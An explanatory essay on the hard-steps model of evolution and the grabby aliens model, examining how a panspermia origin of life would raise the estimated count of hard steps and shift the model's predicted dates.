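# Panspermia and the count of hard steps in the grabby aliens model

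## Hard steps, grabby civilizations and the estimate of six

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) proposed the grabby aliens model, a statistical model of when and where fast-expanding civilizations arise in the universe, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They use Earth's past to estimate one of the model's inputs, the number of improbable steps that life had to complete before a civilization could appear. But if life began on an older planet and travelled here, as the panspermia hypothesis holds, a count from Earth's record alone will miss some of the steps.

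### Carter's model

The method comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who compared two timescales in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Life on Earth took roughly 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion. These timescales have no obvious connection, since the pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things and how fast a star burns depends on the weakness of gravity. The average time evolution needs to produce observers should therefore be either much shorter or much longer than the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, humans should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few that succeeded would tend to do so late. Humanity's timing fits the second case, and Carter concluded that civilizations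 are exceedingly rare.

He modelled evolution as a series of required steps, each with a constant chance of happening per unit of time. A planet can support these steps only for a limited period, called its window. An easy step has an average waiting time well below the window, so it almost always happens. A hard step has one far above the window, so on most planets it never happens. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates the difference with a die. Throwing two sixes in a row is like an easy step if there are hundreds of throws, and like a hard step if there are only a dozen.

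Suppose a hard step has a rate λ per billion years and the window lasts for a time T. The chance that it happens in time is 1 − e^(−λT), and because λT is tiny this is very nearly λT. Double the window and the chance doubles. With n hard steps, each one multiplies the total by its own rate and by another factor of T. A factor of 1/n! also appears, because the steps must come in the right order. The chance of finishing is then

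P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ Tⁿ / n!

This chance grows as the nth power of the time available, where n is the number of hard steps. The exponent n is called the planet power. With six hard steps, a planet whose window is twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance. The rates of the steps affect how small the chance is, but not the exponent.

Over a window much shorter than its expected waiting time, a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. On a planet that completes all n steps, their dates are therefore distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T and then sorted. The points divide the line into n + 1 intervals, one before each step and one between the last step and the end of the window. By symmetry, each interval averages T/(n + 1), regardless of how hard the steps are. A step with an expected wait of a hundred billion years and a step with an expected wait of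 a quadrillion take the same time on average wherever both succeed, though fewer planets complete the harder one. Because the time left after the last step has the same average as the steps, a planet's future habitability is evidence of how many hard steps lie in its past.

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out this equal-duration result in 1998. He reported in *New Hard Steps Results*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the statistician David Aldous later extended it to branching trees of evolutionary paths, in which any of several processes could happen first. Aldous also warned against relying too much on simple models. Cancer researchers, however, have used the same model since the 1950s, with mutations in a cell as the steps. Hanson and colleagues note that cancer rates follow the power law, typically with six or seven hard mutations.

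Some events in the history of life may be neither easy nor hard steps. A delay step takes a roughly fixed time, such as the time needed to fill a chemical sink in the oceans. It shortens the window left for the hard steps, as easy steps do on a smaller scale. A try-once step succeeds or fails immediately, with no second attempt, whereas Hanson calls a hard step a "try-try" step. A try-once step lowers the chance of success by the same factor however long the window is, so it makes civilizations rarer without adding to n. The count of hard steps therefore does not measure how improbable life is, since a planet could have a try-once step with odds of a trillion to one against success and still have a planet power of zero.

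### Grabby civilizations and the early arrival of humans

Hanson and colleagues extend the power law from single planets to the universe. In their model, a grabby civilization expands at a steady high speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and ends only if another one displaces it.

The model has three parameters. The birth rate sets how often grabby civilizations arise, and Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating the present date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from those civilizations' dates of origin. They estimate the expansion speed from the lack of altered regions in the sky. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, huge altered regions would be in view. If one expands at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, it arrives so soon after its own light that an observer at a typical date of origin is more likely to see no such regions than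 to see one. Hanson and colleagues infer from the empty sky that the speed is over half that of light. The third parameter, the volume power, describes how the chance that a grabby civilization has originated in a galaxy-sized region grows with time. That chance rises as a power of the time since the Big Bang, and the volume power is the exponent, whose value comes from the count of hard steps.

The main reason for believing in such civilizations is that humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them around two thousand times longer. If their planets can host life, nearly all advanced life should appear in the far future. This follows from the Tⁿ rule, under which a window ten times as long makes advanced life a million times as likely if there are six hard steps. Hanson and colleagues combined the rule with estimates of star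 formation and planet lifetimes to see where humanity falls in the predicted order. With a planet power of six, humans rank among the earliest 11% even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans rank among the earliest 1%.

One way to explain humanity's early date is to deny that planets of small, long-lived stars can host advanced life, for instance because of stellar flares or because such planets always keep one face towards their star. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes advanced life must follow a path close to Earth's, whereas many planets seem to be ocean worlds on which most of these problems hardly matter. They instead propose that there is a deadline, because if grabby civilizations soon fill the universe, no later civilization can arise in empty space. Any civilization that sees an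 empty sky must therefore have appeared before the deadline, and the human date is unremarkable among those civilizations.

The number of hard steps thus sets the volume power and also creates the puzzle that the model solves, which is why humans are so early. The calculation puts more than 99% of advanced life after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond about 50 billion years. If the number of steps is low enough and planets are short-lived, humans are not strikingly early and there is little for the deadline to explain.

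### From two durations to six

The estimate itself takes a few lines. Hanson and colleagues put Earth's window for hard steps at about 5.4 billion years. They pick out two stretches of it as the most informative: the 1.1 billion years that remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, and the 0.4 billion years between the time Earth became habitable and the first appearance of life. If only hard steps have happened on Earth, with no delays or easy steps, each stretch should average 5.4/(e + 1), where e is the number of hard steps so far. Solving for e gives

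- from the time remaining: 5.4/1.1 − 1 = 3.9 steps
- from the time before life: 5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5 steps

The wait for life could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 billion years, so the higher figure could be anywhere from 5.7 to 26. From these numbers they suggest "a middle estimate of at least 6".

Hanson and colleagues then adopt a volume power of 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. The six steps on a planet and the power of six for a galaxy are different quantities that happen to have the same value. Delays in Earth's past would lower the volume power. Hard steps before Earth and hard steps still to come raise it, as does the changing mix of planets in a galaxy-sized region, which usually gives the region a steeper power law than any one of its planets. They also simplify the expansion of the universe, which by their estimate understates the effective power by about a factor of three,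 so they call six conservative.

Two durations are little evidence, and these differ by a factor of about three. That difference is consistent with the model, because random points on a line are unevenly spaced. With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, each stretch averages 0.77 billion years with a standard deviation of 0.67, so both 0.4 and 1.1 are within one standard deviation of the average. Many other counts fit the two durations too. For n hard steps, the joint probability of the two stretches, as fractions a and b of the window, is proportional to n(n − 1)(1 − a − b)^(n−2). It peaks at six or seven steps and stays within half of its maximum for every count from 3 to 13. The range of 3 to 12 is therefore about what the data can support, and they give no strong reason to prefer six within it. Carter likewise said that his own best fit, also six, should not "be taken too seriously".

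The time remaining is uncertain, and estimates of the number of hard steps have changed with it. In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable until the Sun ran short of hydrogen, about 5 billion years from now, and estimated one or two hard steps. By 2007 climate models had cut the remaining time to about 1 billion years, and his estimate rose to between four and eight. Newer modelling allows the biosphere as much as 1.8 billion years. Using that figure instead of 1.1 billion, and lengthening the habitable window to match, lowers the implied number of steps from 3.9 to 2.4. Carter wrote that two steps would be the better estimate if 2 billion years or more remained.

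The spacing of the great transitions between the first life and humans is another source of evidence. The most common candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with nuclei, animals, and humans. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, calculate an average gap of 0.84 billion years between them, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years. This even spacing supports a count of about five or six hard steps less strongly than it appears to, because proponents have used even spacing as one of the criteria for picking candidates. The gaps are also more regular than those between random points would usually be.

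### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astronomers, cite this regularity as a reason for the model's popularity, but in a 2025 paper in *Science Advances* they say they think the model may be unnecessary. Carter had ruled out that evolution is naturally quick because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it. Mills and colleagues answer that geology delayed it. For most of its history, Earth's surface could not have supported humans, or animals, or perhaps complex cells. Each innovation may have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it, in which case the timetable would reflect slow changes in the oceans and atmosphere. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth became able to support them late. The published version puts the oxygen threshold for long-term human habitation at 53 to 59% of today's level, according to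 the summary in Astrobiology.com's *Origin & Evolution of Life*.

Mills and colleagues also dispute the main biological argument for hard steps, which is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Extinction could have erased other instances. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic structures from bacteria some 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants and algae, and only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would think that only the ancestor of plants and algae had acquired such structures. A step's success can also prevent it from happening again. The first organisms to fill a niche crowd out later entrants, and photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life first formed. Mills and colleagues offer an alternative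 to the hard-steps model without claiming to have refuted it, and say that telescopes could test their alternative by checking whether Earth-like planets commonly pass through the same sequence of atmospheres as Earth.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that any single transition might have waited for the environment, since nobody knows enough to say otherwise, but objects that the paper leaves the overall pattern unexplained. Life appeared soon after Earth could support it, about a billion years of habitability remain, and the gaps between the great transitions are similar in length to each other and to both of those intervals. Hard steps predict all of this. Hanson sees no reason why gaps that merely reflect geology should resemble the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and he calls the match a "remarkable coincidence".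 He adds that the universe looks empty. He estimates that grabby life appears about once per million galaxies, so something must make it rare. If nothing up to the present human stage was improbable, he argues, then either an extremely large try-once step lies between humanity and visible expansion, or such expansion is impossible.

The coincidence argument has some force, but the match is loose, since the gaps are 0.84 billion years and the remaining time is 1.1 billion, or perhaps 1.8 billion. The argument from emptiness gives weaker support for the count of hard steps, because try-once steps could account for all the rarity that an empty universe requires without adding to n.

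Much of the dispute is about whether the rise of oxygen was a hard step or an external event that life had to wait for. Carter considered the suggestion that it was external, which would shrink the effective window to roughly 2 billion years and the count to one or two. He preferred to treat it as a hard step or the direct result of one, since living things produced the oxygen and buried the carbon that would otherwise have used it up. A history could also include both hard steps and waiting, and Hanson accepts that the model works with fewer hard steps if waiting took up part of the time. If 3 of the 5.4 billion years went on waiting, the 1.1 billion years still left in the window would point to a single hard step (2.4/1.1 − 1 = 1.2). Timing alone cannot distinguish that history from one with four hard steps.

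### How soon life began

The higher figure, 12.5, also assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. An early start can equally well be a sign that life forms easily. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) calculates how strongly the dates favour an easy start to abiogenesis (the origin of life from non-living matter). If intelligence takes about 4 billion years to evolve, astronomers can only evolve on planets where life started early, so they will find that life started early on their own planet however rare that is. Kipping's formula allows for this and gives a minimum for the odds of a fast process against a slow one.

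The result depends on which evidence for early life one accepts. The oceans had formed by about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest fossils that Kipping uses are layered microbial mounds from Greenland. Older evidence includes a carbon isotope ratio that may be a trace of life. The oldest date comes from a 2024 study comparing genes that had duplicated before the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the organism from which all known life descends. The study placed LUCA between 4.09 and 4.33 billion years ago.

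| Evidence | Age (billion years) | Time after first oceans (billion years) | Hard steps by the 5.4/t − 1 formula | Kipping's minimum odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbial mounds, Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes | 4.1 | 0.3 | 17 | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA, from gene comparison | 4.2 | 0.2 | 26 | 13 to 1 |

Only the LUCA date passes 10 to 1, the usual statistical threshold for strong evidence, and Kipping cautions that such a recent result may not hold up. If it does, the 0.4 billion years that Hanson and colleagues used is about twice as long as it should be. The shorter wait alone would raise the implied count from 12.5 to 26, but combined with the time remaining, it raises the most probable count only from about seven to eight.

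Kipping's odds for a fast start also depend on how many hard steps came after life began. For these dates his formula reduces to T/(2t), where T is the lifespan of the biosphere and t is the wait for life. The 2 appears because Kipping treats everything from the first cell to humans as one process. If life and intelligence are two hard steps in a row, the chance that life appears within the first stretch t is about 2t/T, whereas a fast process would almost certainly produce life by then. If there are six hard steps in total, five come after life begins, and the chance of so early a start rises to about 6t/T because all five must happen in the time that remains. The odds for a fast start then fall from 13 to 1 to between 4 and 5 to 1, so someone who already accepts six hard steps should find early life only mildly surprising.

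Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use a different method to reach a similarly cautious conclusion, that early life does not rule out a universe in which life is very rare. They treat the rate at which life starts as unknown across many orders of magnitude. An early start makes high rates somewhat more credible. But as the rate falls, the probability of the observed date levels off above zero, because any observer must live on a planet where life started in time. If life began after 0.5 billion years, the best-fitting rate gives a probability only three to seven times that minimum, depending on whether the calculation also uses humanity's own date of arrival.

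If life does start easily, the time it took to appear is not evidence about the spacing of hard steps, and the estimate of 12.5 steps no longer applies. That leaves only the estimate based on the time remaining. After subtracting 0.4 billion years for the easy start, this estimate is 5.0/1.1 − 1, or about 3.5 steps, which is still within the range of 3 to 12 but near the bottom.

Both readings assume that the process began on Earth. Hanson and colleagues suspect that it did not, because even the simplest known organisms are so complex that hard steps may have preceded Earth. Kipping states the assumption and tests two alternatives. An origin on Mars leaves his odds at about 9 to 1. He rejects arrival from another star because interstellar objects hit Earth only about once every 200 million years, so nearly all of them would have to carry life. But that rate applies to the Sun's present surroundings,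 and Hanson's version of panspermia places the transfer in the crowded group of stars where the Sun formed.

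## How an earlier origin changes the count and the predicted dates

The count of hard steps in the grabby aliens model includes every hard step between dead matter and a civilization that expands across space, wherever those steps happened. Earth's rocks and fossils hold evidence only of the steps that happened on Earth. If living cells had already completed some hard steps before they arrived here, a count based on Earth's record is too low, and the volume power estimated from it is probably too low as well.

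The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to hard steps. Try-once steps on an earlier planet would make life rarer and leave the power unchanged. The journey to Earth may have been a try-once step. Hanson treats it as one in his Overcoming Bias post *Searching For Eden*, where Eden is a hypothetical planet on which Earth's life began. If rocks could instead carry life between stars at any time, at a low and constant rate, the journey would be a hard step and add one to the count.

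Hanson and colleagues accept the objection in principle, but they keep a volume power of 6 in their calculations and treat any obstacles still ahead of humanity as try-once steps or short delays. They also assume no panspermia when they calculate how early humanity appeared. They exclude most stars in the early universe because nearby stellar explosions would have killed complex life. Such explosions do much less damage to simple life, which is all an Eden would have had to support, so panspermia would make some of those stars candidates again.

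### Three recounts

The size of the correction depends on where life began. These calculations are illustrative because they apply the rule of equal average intervals to histories that nobody has observed.

| Where life began | Calculation (billions of years) | Hard steps up to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5.4/1.1 − 1 and 5.4/0.4 − 1 | 3.9 and 12.5 |
| Mars | 5.4/1.1 − 1 and 5.4/0.6 − 1 | 3.9 and 8 |
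| Eden, at Earth's pace | (5.5 + 5.4)/1.1 − 1 | 8.9 |
| Eden, six steps on each planet | 6 + 6 | 12 |

If life began on Earth, the count does not change. For an origin on Mars, the physicist Davies suggests in *Does Life's Rapid Appearance Imply a Martian Origin?* that Mars was fit for life 4.5 billion years ago and that life had reached Earth by 3.9 billion years ago. That leaves about 0.6 billion years for life to begin, which lowers the estimate based on the wait for life from 12.5 to 8. Counting from when Mars became fit for life also lengthens the whole window slightly, to 5.6 billion years, which makes the two estimates 4.1 and 8.3. They are closer than before, but the most probable count only changes from six or seven to six.

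Carter also considered a Martian origin, which raises his count from five hard steps to six. He takes the very short wait for life on Earth as a sign that its origin was easy, so he counts that step as hard only if life began on Mars, where the wait was longer. In the formula that Hanson and colleagues use, the same short wait implies a large number of hard steps. Either way the total is near six, so a Martian origin does little to weaken the model. It is also the easier kind of panspermia to defend physically, since Turyshev (2026) concludes that transfer by rock is credible only within the Solar System.

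An Eden makes a larger difference. In *Four Cases for Panspermia*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson places it around a star that formed near the peak of star formation, about 4 billion years after the Big Bang and 5.5 billion years before Earth. The 0.4 billion years before life appeared on Earth would then measure how long life took to arrive and give no information about its origin, so the estimate of 12.5 steps would no longer apply. That would leave only the estimate of 3.9 steps for Earth, based on the time remaining, or about one step every 1.1 billion years. At that pace, 5.5 billion years on Eden would add five steps, for a total of about nine.

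Hanson gets twelve hard steps by assuming roughly six on each planet. However, the six for Earth was a compromise between estimates of 3.9 and 12.5, and the higher estimate no longer applies if life began on Eden. The great transitions give six slightly more support, since Carter names six candidates. But the first is the origin of life, which would have happened on Eden, so at most five are left for Earth. A total of nine is therefore easier to defend than twelve, though neither has much support.

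Earth's record does not determine the number of steps on Eden. Steps would come at the same pace on both planets if Eden and Earth acted as one continuous window, but life may have finished its hard steps on Eden early, or needed many more of them there. Even with one continuous window, the evidence is a single stretch of 1.1 billion years out of 10.9. The probability of a stretch that long is at least half its maximum for every total from 3 to 25. The estimated total also depends on how long Earth stays habitable. If that is another 1.8 billion years, the same calculation gives 5.4 steps instead of 8.9, fewer than the six the model already uses.

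Hanson prefers a higher number mostly because he judges living things to be so complex and well integrated. He estimates at least ten hard steps and suggests that most of them may have happened on Eden. He also allows for two earlier planets in succession, which would give life more time but require a second unlikely journey.

### Many steps and long-lived planets

The Sun's age offers some indirect evidence. The Sun formed 9.2 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a star with advanced life if many hard steps are necessary and planets can stay habitable for a long time. A planet that formed 4 billion years after the Big Bang and is still habitable has existed for 9.8 billion years, compared with Earth's 4.6 billion. With three hard steps, it is about 10 times as likely as Earth to have produced advanced life by now. The ratio is about 90 with six steps and nearly 9,000 with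 twelve.

Hanson and colleagues considered all stars whose planets have produced advanced life by today. They calculated that if some planets stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years, fewer than about 10% of these stars would have formed as late as the Sun, unless the planet power is about 4 or less. They conclude that the Sun's late formation favours either a low count of hard steps or panspermia. With panspermia, some steps would have happened around an older star, and the Sun would have had to form late enough to leave time for them.

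This is modest support for an Eden, because a one-in-ten chance is not very surprising and the difficulty disappears if planets never stay habitable for as long as 20 billion years. Panspermia also raises the question of why humans are on Earth rather than on Eden, since life on a long-lived Eden could have completed the remaining steps there without an unlikely journey. Hanson's account suggests that Eden may have been too harsh for complex life, or may have seeded many young planets at once.

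Tristan Cook found the same conflict between many steps and long-lived planets when he replicated and extended the model. He mainly studied how its conclusions depend on the way one reasons from humanity's existence. Hanson describes and answers his results in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias. Cook reproduced the finding that humans look earlier as the number of steps and the lifetimes of planets increase, but he drew a different conclusion.

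In a simple version of the model without grabby civilizations, Cook gave half the planets a lifetime of 5 billion years and half a lifetime of 100 billion, and started with every number of hard steps equally likely. After updating on the fact that humans appeared after 4.5 billion years, he found that the result overwhelmingly favoured a single hard step, with almost no weight on more than two. Each extra step makes such an early appearance at least ten times less likely, because with more steps a larger share of civilizations appears late in the life of the long-lived planets. Cook concluded that a large number of steps is incompatible with long planet lifetimes.

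Hanson replies that this is his own point, since the conflict arises only without a deadline. Cook's full model includes a deadline and still favours short-lived planets, which Hanson attributes to the starting assumptions. Cook used three sets of assumptions, with median counts of zero, one and three hard steps, and a median of about 10 billion years for the longest time any planet stays habitable. When Cook raised that median to 500 billion years, updating on the evidence lowered it to 7 billion. About 60% of the probability went to cases with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, which is too few to create a deadline. Cook therefore did not replicate the conclusion that grabby civilizations lie in humanity's future.

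Hanson is right that starting assumptions which favour few steps are a poor test of what many steps would imply. But a future deadline rules out only civilizations that would appear after it. It does not explain why the Sun formed so late, since older planets have already had more time than Earth. A higher count makes both our early arrival and the Sun's late formation harder to explain. Unless planets are short-lived, someone who adds six steps for Eden needs the deadline more than before, and also needs some of those steps to have happened around another star.

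### From planets to galaxies

With twelve hard steps in total, the volume power could be higher than twelve, because a galaxy keeps forming stars and so gains planets as its existing ones age. If stars formed at a constant rate and their planets stayed habitable forever, a galaxy's chance of producing a civilization would rise as tⁿ⁺¹, compared with tⁿ for a single planet. A rising rate of star formation would increase the power further.

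Short planet lifetimes have the opposite effect. If no planet lasts more than 5 billion years, a galaxy's output of civilizations depends on how many stars formed in the last 5 billion years. Additional hard steps then make civilizations rarer without making their numbers grow much faster. Hanson and colleagues compared the two powers across a range of assumptions and found that the volume power is higher for all but the shortest lifetimes, unless humanity is among the earliest grabby civilizations.

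With an Eden, life evolves on one planet and then travels to another, like Earth, where it continues to evolve. Six hard steps on each would give a galaxy a power of twelve or more if both kinds of planet stayed habitable long enough. If planets like Earth last only 5.4 billion years, the six steps on Earth add little to the growth over time, and most of the power comes from the steps on Eden and from star formation. The model's simplified treatment of the expansion of the universe matters at least as much, since correcting it would roughly triple the effective power, while going from six steps to twelve only doubles the count.

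A volume power of nine or twelve is also within the range of 3 to 12 that Hanson and colleagues call plausible, and they ran some calculations with powers as high as 50. The panspermia objection gives a reason to prefer the upper part of their range, but it does not require powers beyond those they have already explored.

### Dates, distances and neighbours

Hanson and colleagues give detailed predictions for two scenarios. In one, the volume power is 6 and civilizations expand at half the speed of light. In the other, the power is 12 and they expand at three quarters of the speed of light.

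| Prediction (billions of years) | Power 6, half light speed | Power 12, three-quarters light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest 1% of origins, time after Big Bang | up to 8.99 | up to 10.20 |
| Middle half of origins, time after Big Bang | 15.25 to 21.24 | 13.46 to 16.02 |
| Middle half of waits from origin to meeting another | 0.49 to 2.23 | 0.19 to 0.88 |

Civilizations appear closer together in time at the higher power because the chance of one appearing rises more steeply. At the universe's present age, a chance that grows as the sixth power of time takes about 1.7 billion years to double, while one that grows as the twelfth power takes about 0.8 billion. Civilizations therefore go from very rare to common faster, and the first to appear has less of a head start over its neighbours, so it meets them sooner and ends up with fewer galaxies.

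Some of the difference between the scenarios may come from speed. In the model's coordinates, which allow for the expansion of the universe, halving the speed halves the average distance between civilizations but leaves their dates of origin and meeting unchanged. Speed does affect the dates when Hanson and colleagues convert them into billions of years. They match the present date to civilizations that see no others when they originate, and such civilizations tend to be early, especially at low speeds. If humanity is early, most other civilizations originate further in the future. The higher speed in the second scenario should therefore bring the predicted dates closer to the present, as the higher power does.

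The published figures do not separate the effects of power and speed, but power probably accounts for most of the bunching in origin dates. At power 6, the middle half of origins ends at a date 39% later than its starting date, compared with 19% later at power 12, and doubling the power should roughly halve this spread on its own. Speed has a much larger effect on territory. The number of galaxies each civilization holds rises as the cube of the speed, so going from half to three quarters of the speed of light multiplies it by about 3.4. This works against the loss of territory from the higher power.

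A higher power makes humans look even earlier and makes the empty sky stronger evidence that grabby civilizations expand fast. It also makes it slightly more plausible that other quiet civilizations, those that never become grabby, have existed in our galaxy. Hanson and colleagues calculate that at power 6 there must be more than ten thousand quiet civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy, and higher powers usually lower that ratio.

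All of this applies whether or not the expanding civilization is biological. An artificial intelligence that spread from Earth at a steady high speed, with or without the people who made it, would meet the definition of a grabby civilization. At a given speed, a higher volume power would make it meet its first rival sooner and hold fewer galaxies when its expansion stopped.

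## Hanson's arguments that life began before Earth

Hanson turned to panspermia because Earth seemed to be the wrong sort of planet. In December 2020, before the grabby aliens paper appeared, Hanson (2020), in *Try-try or try-once Great Filter?*, asked where the theory of hard steps predicts that advanced life should arise. (The Great Filter is whatever makes visible civilizations so rare.) Since a hard step is a search, a planet with more living matter, or with faster-working living matter, makes more attempts at it per year. The rate of every hard step should therefore be proportional to V × M, where V is the volume that supports life and M is the metabolism per unit of volume. With N hard steps and a window W, the Tⁿ rule becomes

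chance of success ∝ (V × M × W)ᴺ

The planet where life succeeded should score high on this measure, but Earth mostly does not. It scores reasonably well on metabolism because it lies near the warm inner edge of the Sun's habitable zone. But Earth is small. Some planets have four times its radius, and so 16 times its surface area. With five hard steps, each of them should be about a million times (16⁵) as likely to produce advanced life. The Sun also burns out much sooner than small stars, which are more numerous. If success instead depends on starting early, the Sun formed too late to be a likely host.

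Parts of this conflict may have ordinary explanations. Neptune has just under four times Earth's radius, so many planets of that size may have no habitable surface. A deadline set by grabby civilizations would remove the advantage of long-lived stars. Still, a habitable planet with only twice Earth's radius would have an advantage by a factor of about a thousand (4⁵).

Hanson says he could accept the conflict if there were only one hard step, but he estimates that there were at least ten. He bases this estimate on how complex cells look to him and offers no count to support it.

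Try-once steps would ease the conflict. Evolution may have settled early on standards such as the genetic code, which then became too entrenched to replace, so a planet with a bad standard was stuck with it. The chance of passing such a step does not depend on the planet's size. If some of the ten steps were try-once steps, N would be smaller. Several could also have happened close together, which fits the short time before life appeared on Earth.

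Later that month, in *Searching For Eden* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson decided that this was not enough. He found it hard to believe that try-once steps account for more than half of total difficulty, and even five hard steps leave a serious conflict. He therefore proposed that many of the steps happened on Eden. Eden could have been larger than Earth and only had to support hardy single cells, so many more planets qualify. He puts the odds of an Eden against an Earth-only history at R × 2ᴺ times the chance of a successful transfer, where R is the number of planets fit for simple life for each one fit for complex life. His proposal implies that the life now found deep in Earth's rock should be early and simple, not descended from surface life that migrated down.

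Eden solves only part of the problem, because Earth still had to complete the remaining steps. The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable suggests that about four hard steps happened on Earth. A habitable planet with 16 times Earth's surface area would still have been about 65,000 times as likely as Earth to complete those four.

Hanson made a broader case in *Four Cases for Panspermia*, also on Overcoming Bias. The post dates from mid-2023 or later, since it quotes *Our Sun Was Born in a Stellar Family Far, Far from Here* from the July/August 2023 issue of Scientific American. He first concedes a strong argument against panspermia, that rocks seem to rarely carry live cells to other planets, and then gives four arguments for it.

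### The complexity of early life

The earliest known life on Earth already looks complex. Hanson sees three possible explanations: it was simpler than it looks, complexity grew much faster at first than later, or life had evolved for billions of years before it reached Earth. He mentions a numerical analysis that supports the third.

Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, used the growth of genomes to estimate when life began. He plotted the amount of functional DNA, excluding repeats, in prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus), cells with nuclei, worms, fish and mammals against the date each group appeared. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line. The functional genome grew about 7.8-fold per billion years, from 500,000 base pairs in the first prokaryotes to 480 million in mammals. Sharov extended the line back to a single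 base pair and reached about 10 billion years ago. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, put the origin at 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, and concluded that Earth was seeded with life from elsewhere.

Their case depends on life's functional genome having grown no faster before the first prokaryotes than after them. They argue that it probably grew more slowly, because the earliest systems copied themselves badly and had no metabolism to supply them with parts. If life began on Earth, its functional genome grew 100,000-fold in a few hundred million years and then only about a thousandfold in the next 3.5 billion.

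The reviewers of the 2006 paper, whose comments the journal printed, were not persuaded. Eugene Koonin pointed out that prokaryotes supply only one of the five points, although they were the only life on Earth for 1.5 to 2 billion years. He knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time, which suggests an early burst, then a long standstill. Sharov replied that slow growth among prokaryotes would push the origin of life back even further, but that is true only if there was no early burst, which is the point in dispute.

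Chris Adami called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data" and compared it to using his own marathon times to predict when he would break the world record. He also objected that life cannot have begun with a few nucleotides, and that the date depends on its unknown starting size. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because on Sharov's trend line, life that started with 100 base pairs would have begun 7.5 billion years ago, and it would have had to start with about 43,000 base pairs to be only as old as Earth.

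Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, reanalysed the same data and allowed for errors in the dates. Such errors make the fitted line too flat and the estimated origin too old. With typical errors of 500 million years, the 95% range for the origin of life just includes the age of Earth, so the data do not rule out an origin on Earth. But the corrected line still puts the origin at 8.5 billion years ago, and by their formula the typical dating error would have to be about 1.8 billion years to bring that down to 4.5 billion.

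The newest version has the same weakness. Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, extrapolated seven measures, including gene number, cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell, and got an average date of 8.6 billion years ago for the origin of life. He calls the analysis speculative and assumes constant growth throughout. The seven measures agree, but they don't support the date independently, because they all rely on that assumption and on similar dates for the same groups of organisms.

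Nobody has measured how fast complexity grew before the first cells, so these extrapolations are weak evidence for an earlier origin. They also fit awkwardly with Hanson's theory, because Sharov and Gordon describe the origin of life as a gradual accumulation of functions, not a lucky event. If they are right, life needed about 5 billion years of steady growth to reach the complexity of bacteria. Such a long delay would be a reason to believe in an Eden, but not to add hard steps to the count.

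### The factor of 4,096

Hanson argues from the power law that life that began on Eden and then moved to Earth had about twice as long to complete the hard steps as life on Earth alone. With his twelve hard steps, six on each planet, the Tⁿ rule favours Eden by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. The corrections below are not his, but they use only his rule and dates.

A fair comparison of the two hypotheses must assume the same number of steps for both. Hanson gets twelve by assuming that Eden existed, so someone who doubts Eden has no reason to accept twelve. If the true number is six, doubling the time favours Eden by a factor of 2⁶, or 64.

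The figure of 4,096 also includes histories that could not have happened. If life completes k of the twelve steps on Eden and the rest on Earth, with a window of length T on each, the chance is proportional to Tᵏ/k! × T¹²⁻ᵏ/(12 − k)!, compared with T¹²/12! for Earth alone. The ratio is 12!/(k!(12 − k)!), the number of ways to choose k things from twelve. The ratios for k from 0 to 12 add up to 4,096. That total includes k = 0, where Eden contributes nothing, and k = 12, where a civilization would have to travel to Earth inside a rock. An even split, with six steps on each planet, gives only 924.

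Another correction favours Hanson. If six hard steps had to come before the first known life, Earth alone had about 0.4 billion years for them, while Eden had 5.5 billion. The later steps happened on Earth either way, so they don't affect the comparison. Eden's advantage is then a factor of (5.5/0.4)⁶, or about 7 million.

| Assumption | Factor in favour of Eden |
|---|---|
| Twelve steps, divided in any way | 4,096 |
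| Twelve steps, six on each planet | 924 |
| Six steps, divided in any way | 64 |
| Six steps before the first known life | about 7 million |
| One step before the first known life | about 14 |

The figure of 7 million best matches Hanson's reasons for believing in Eden, since he thinks most of the difficulty lay in making the first cells. It is also the most fragile. If life took 0.8 billion years to appear, which is within the range Hanson and colleagues allow, the factor falls to about 100,000. The factor also compares Eden only with hard steps on Earth, so it is no evidence against a quick and easy start here. Anyone who finds it incredible that six hard steps fitted into 0.4 billion years can conclude instead that the steps were easy.

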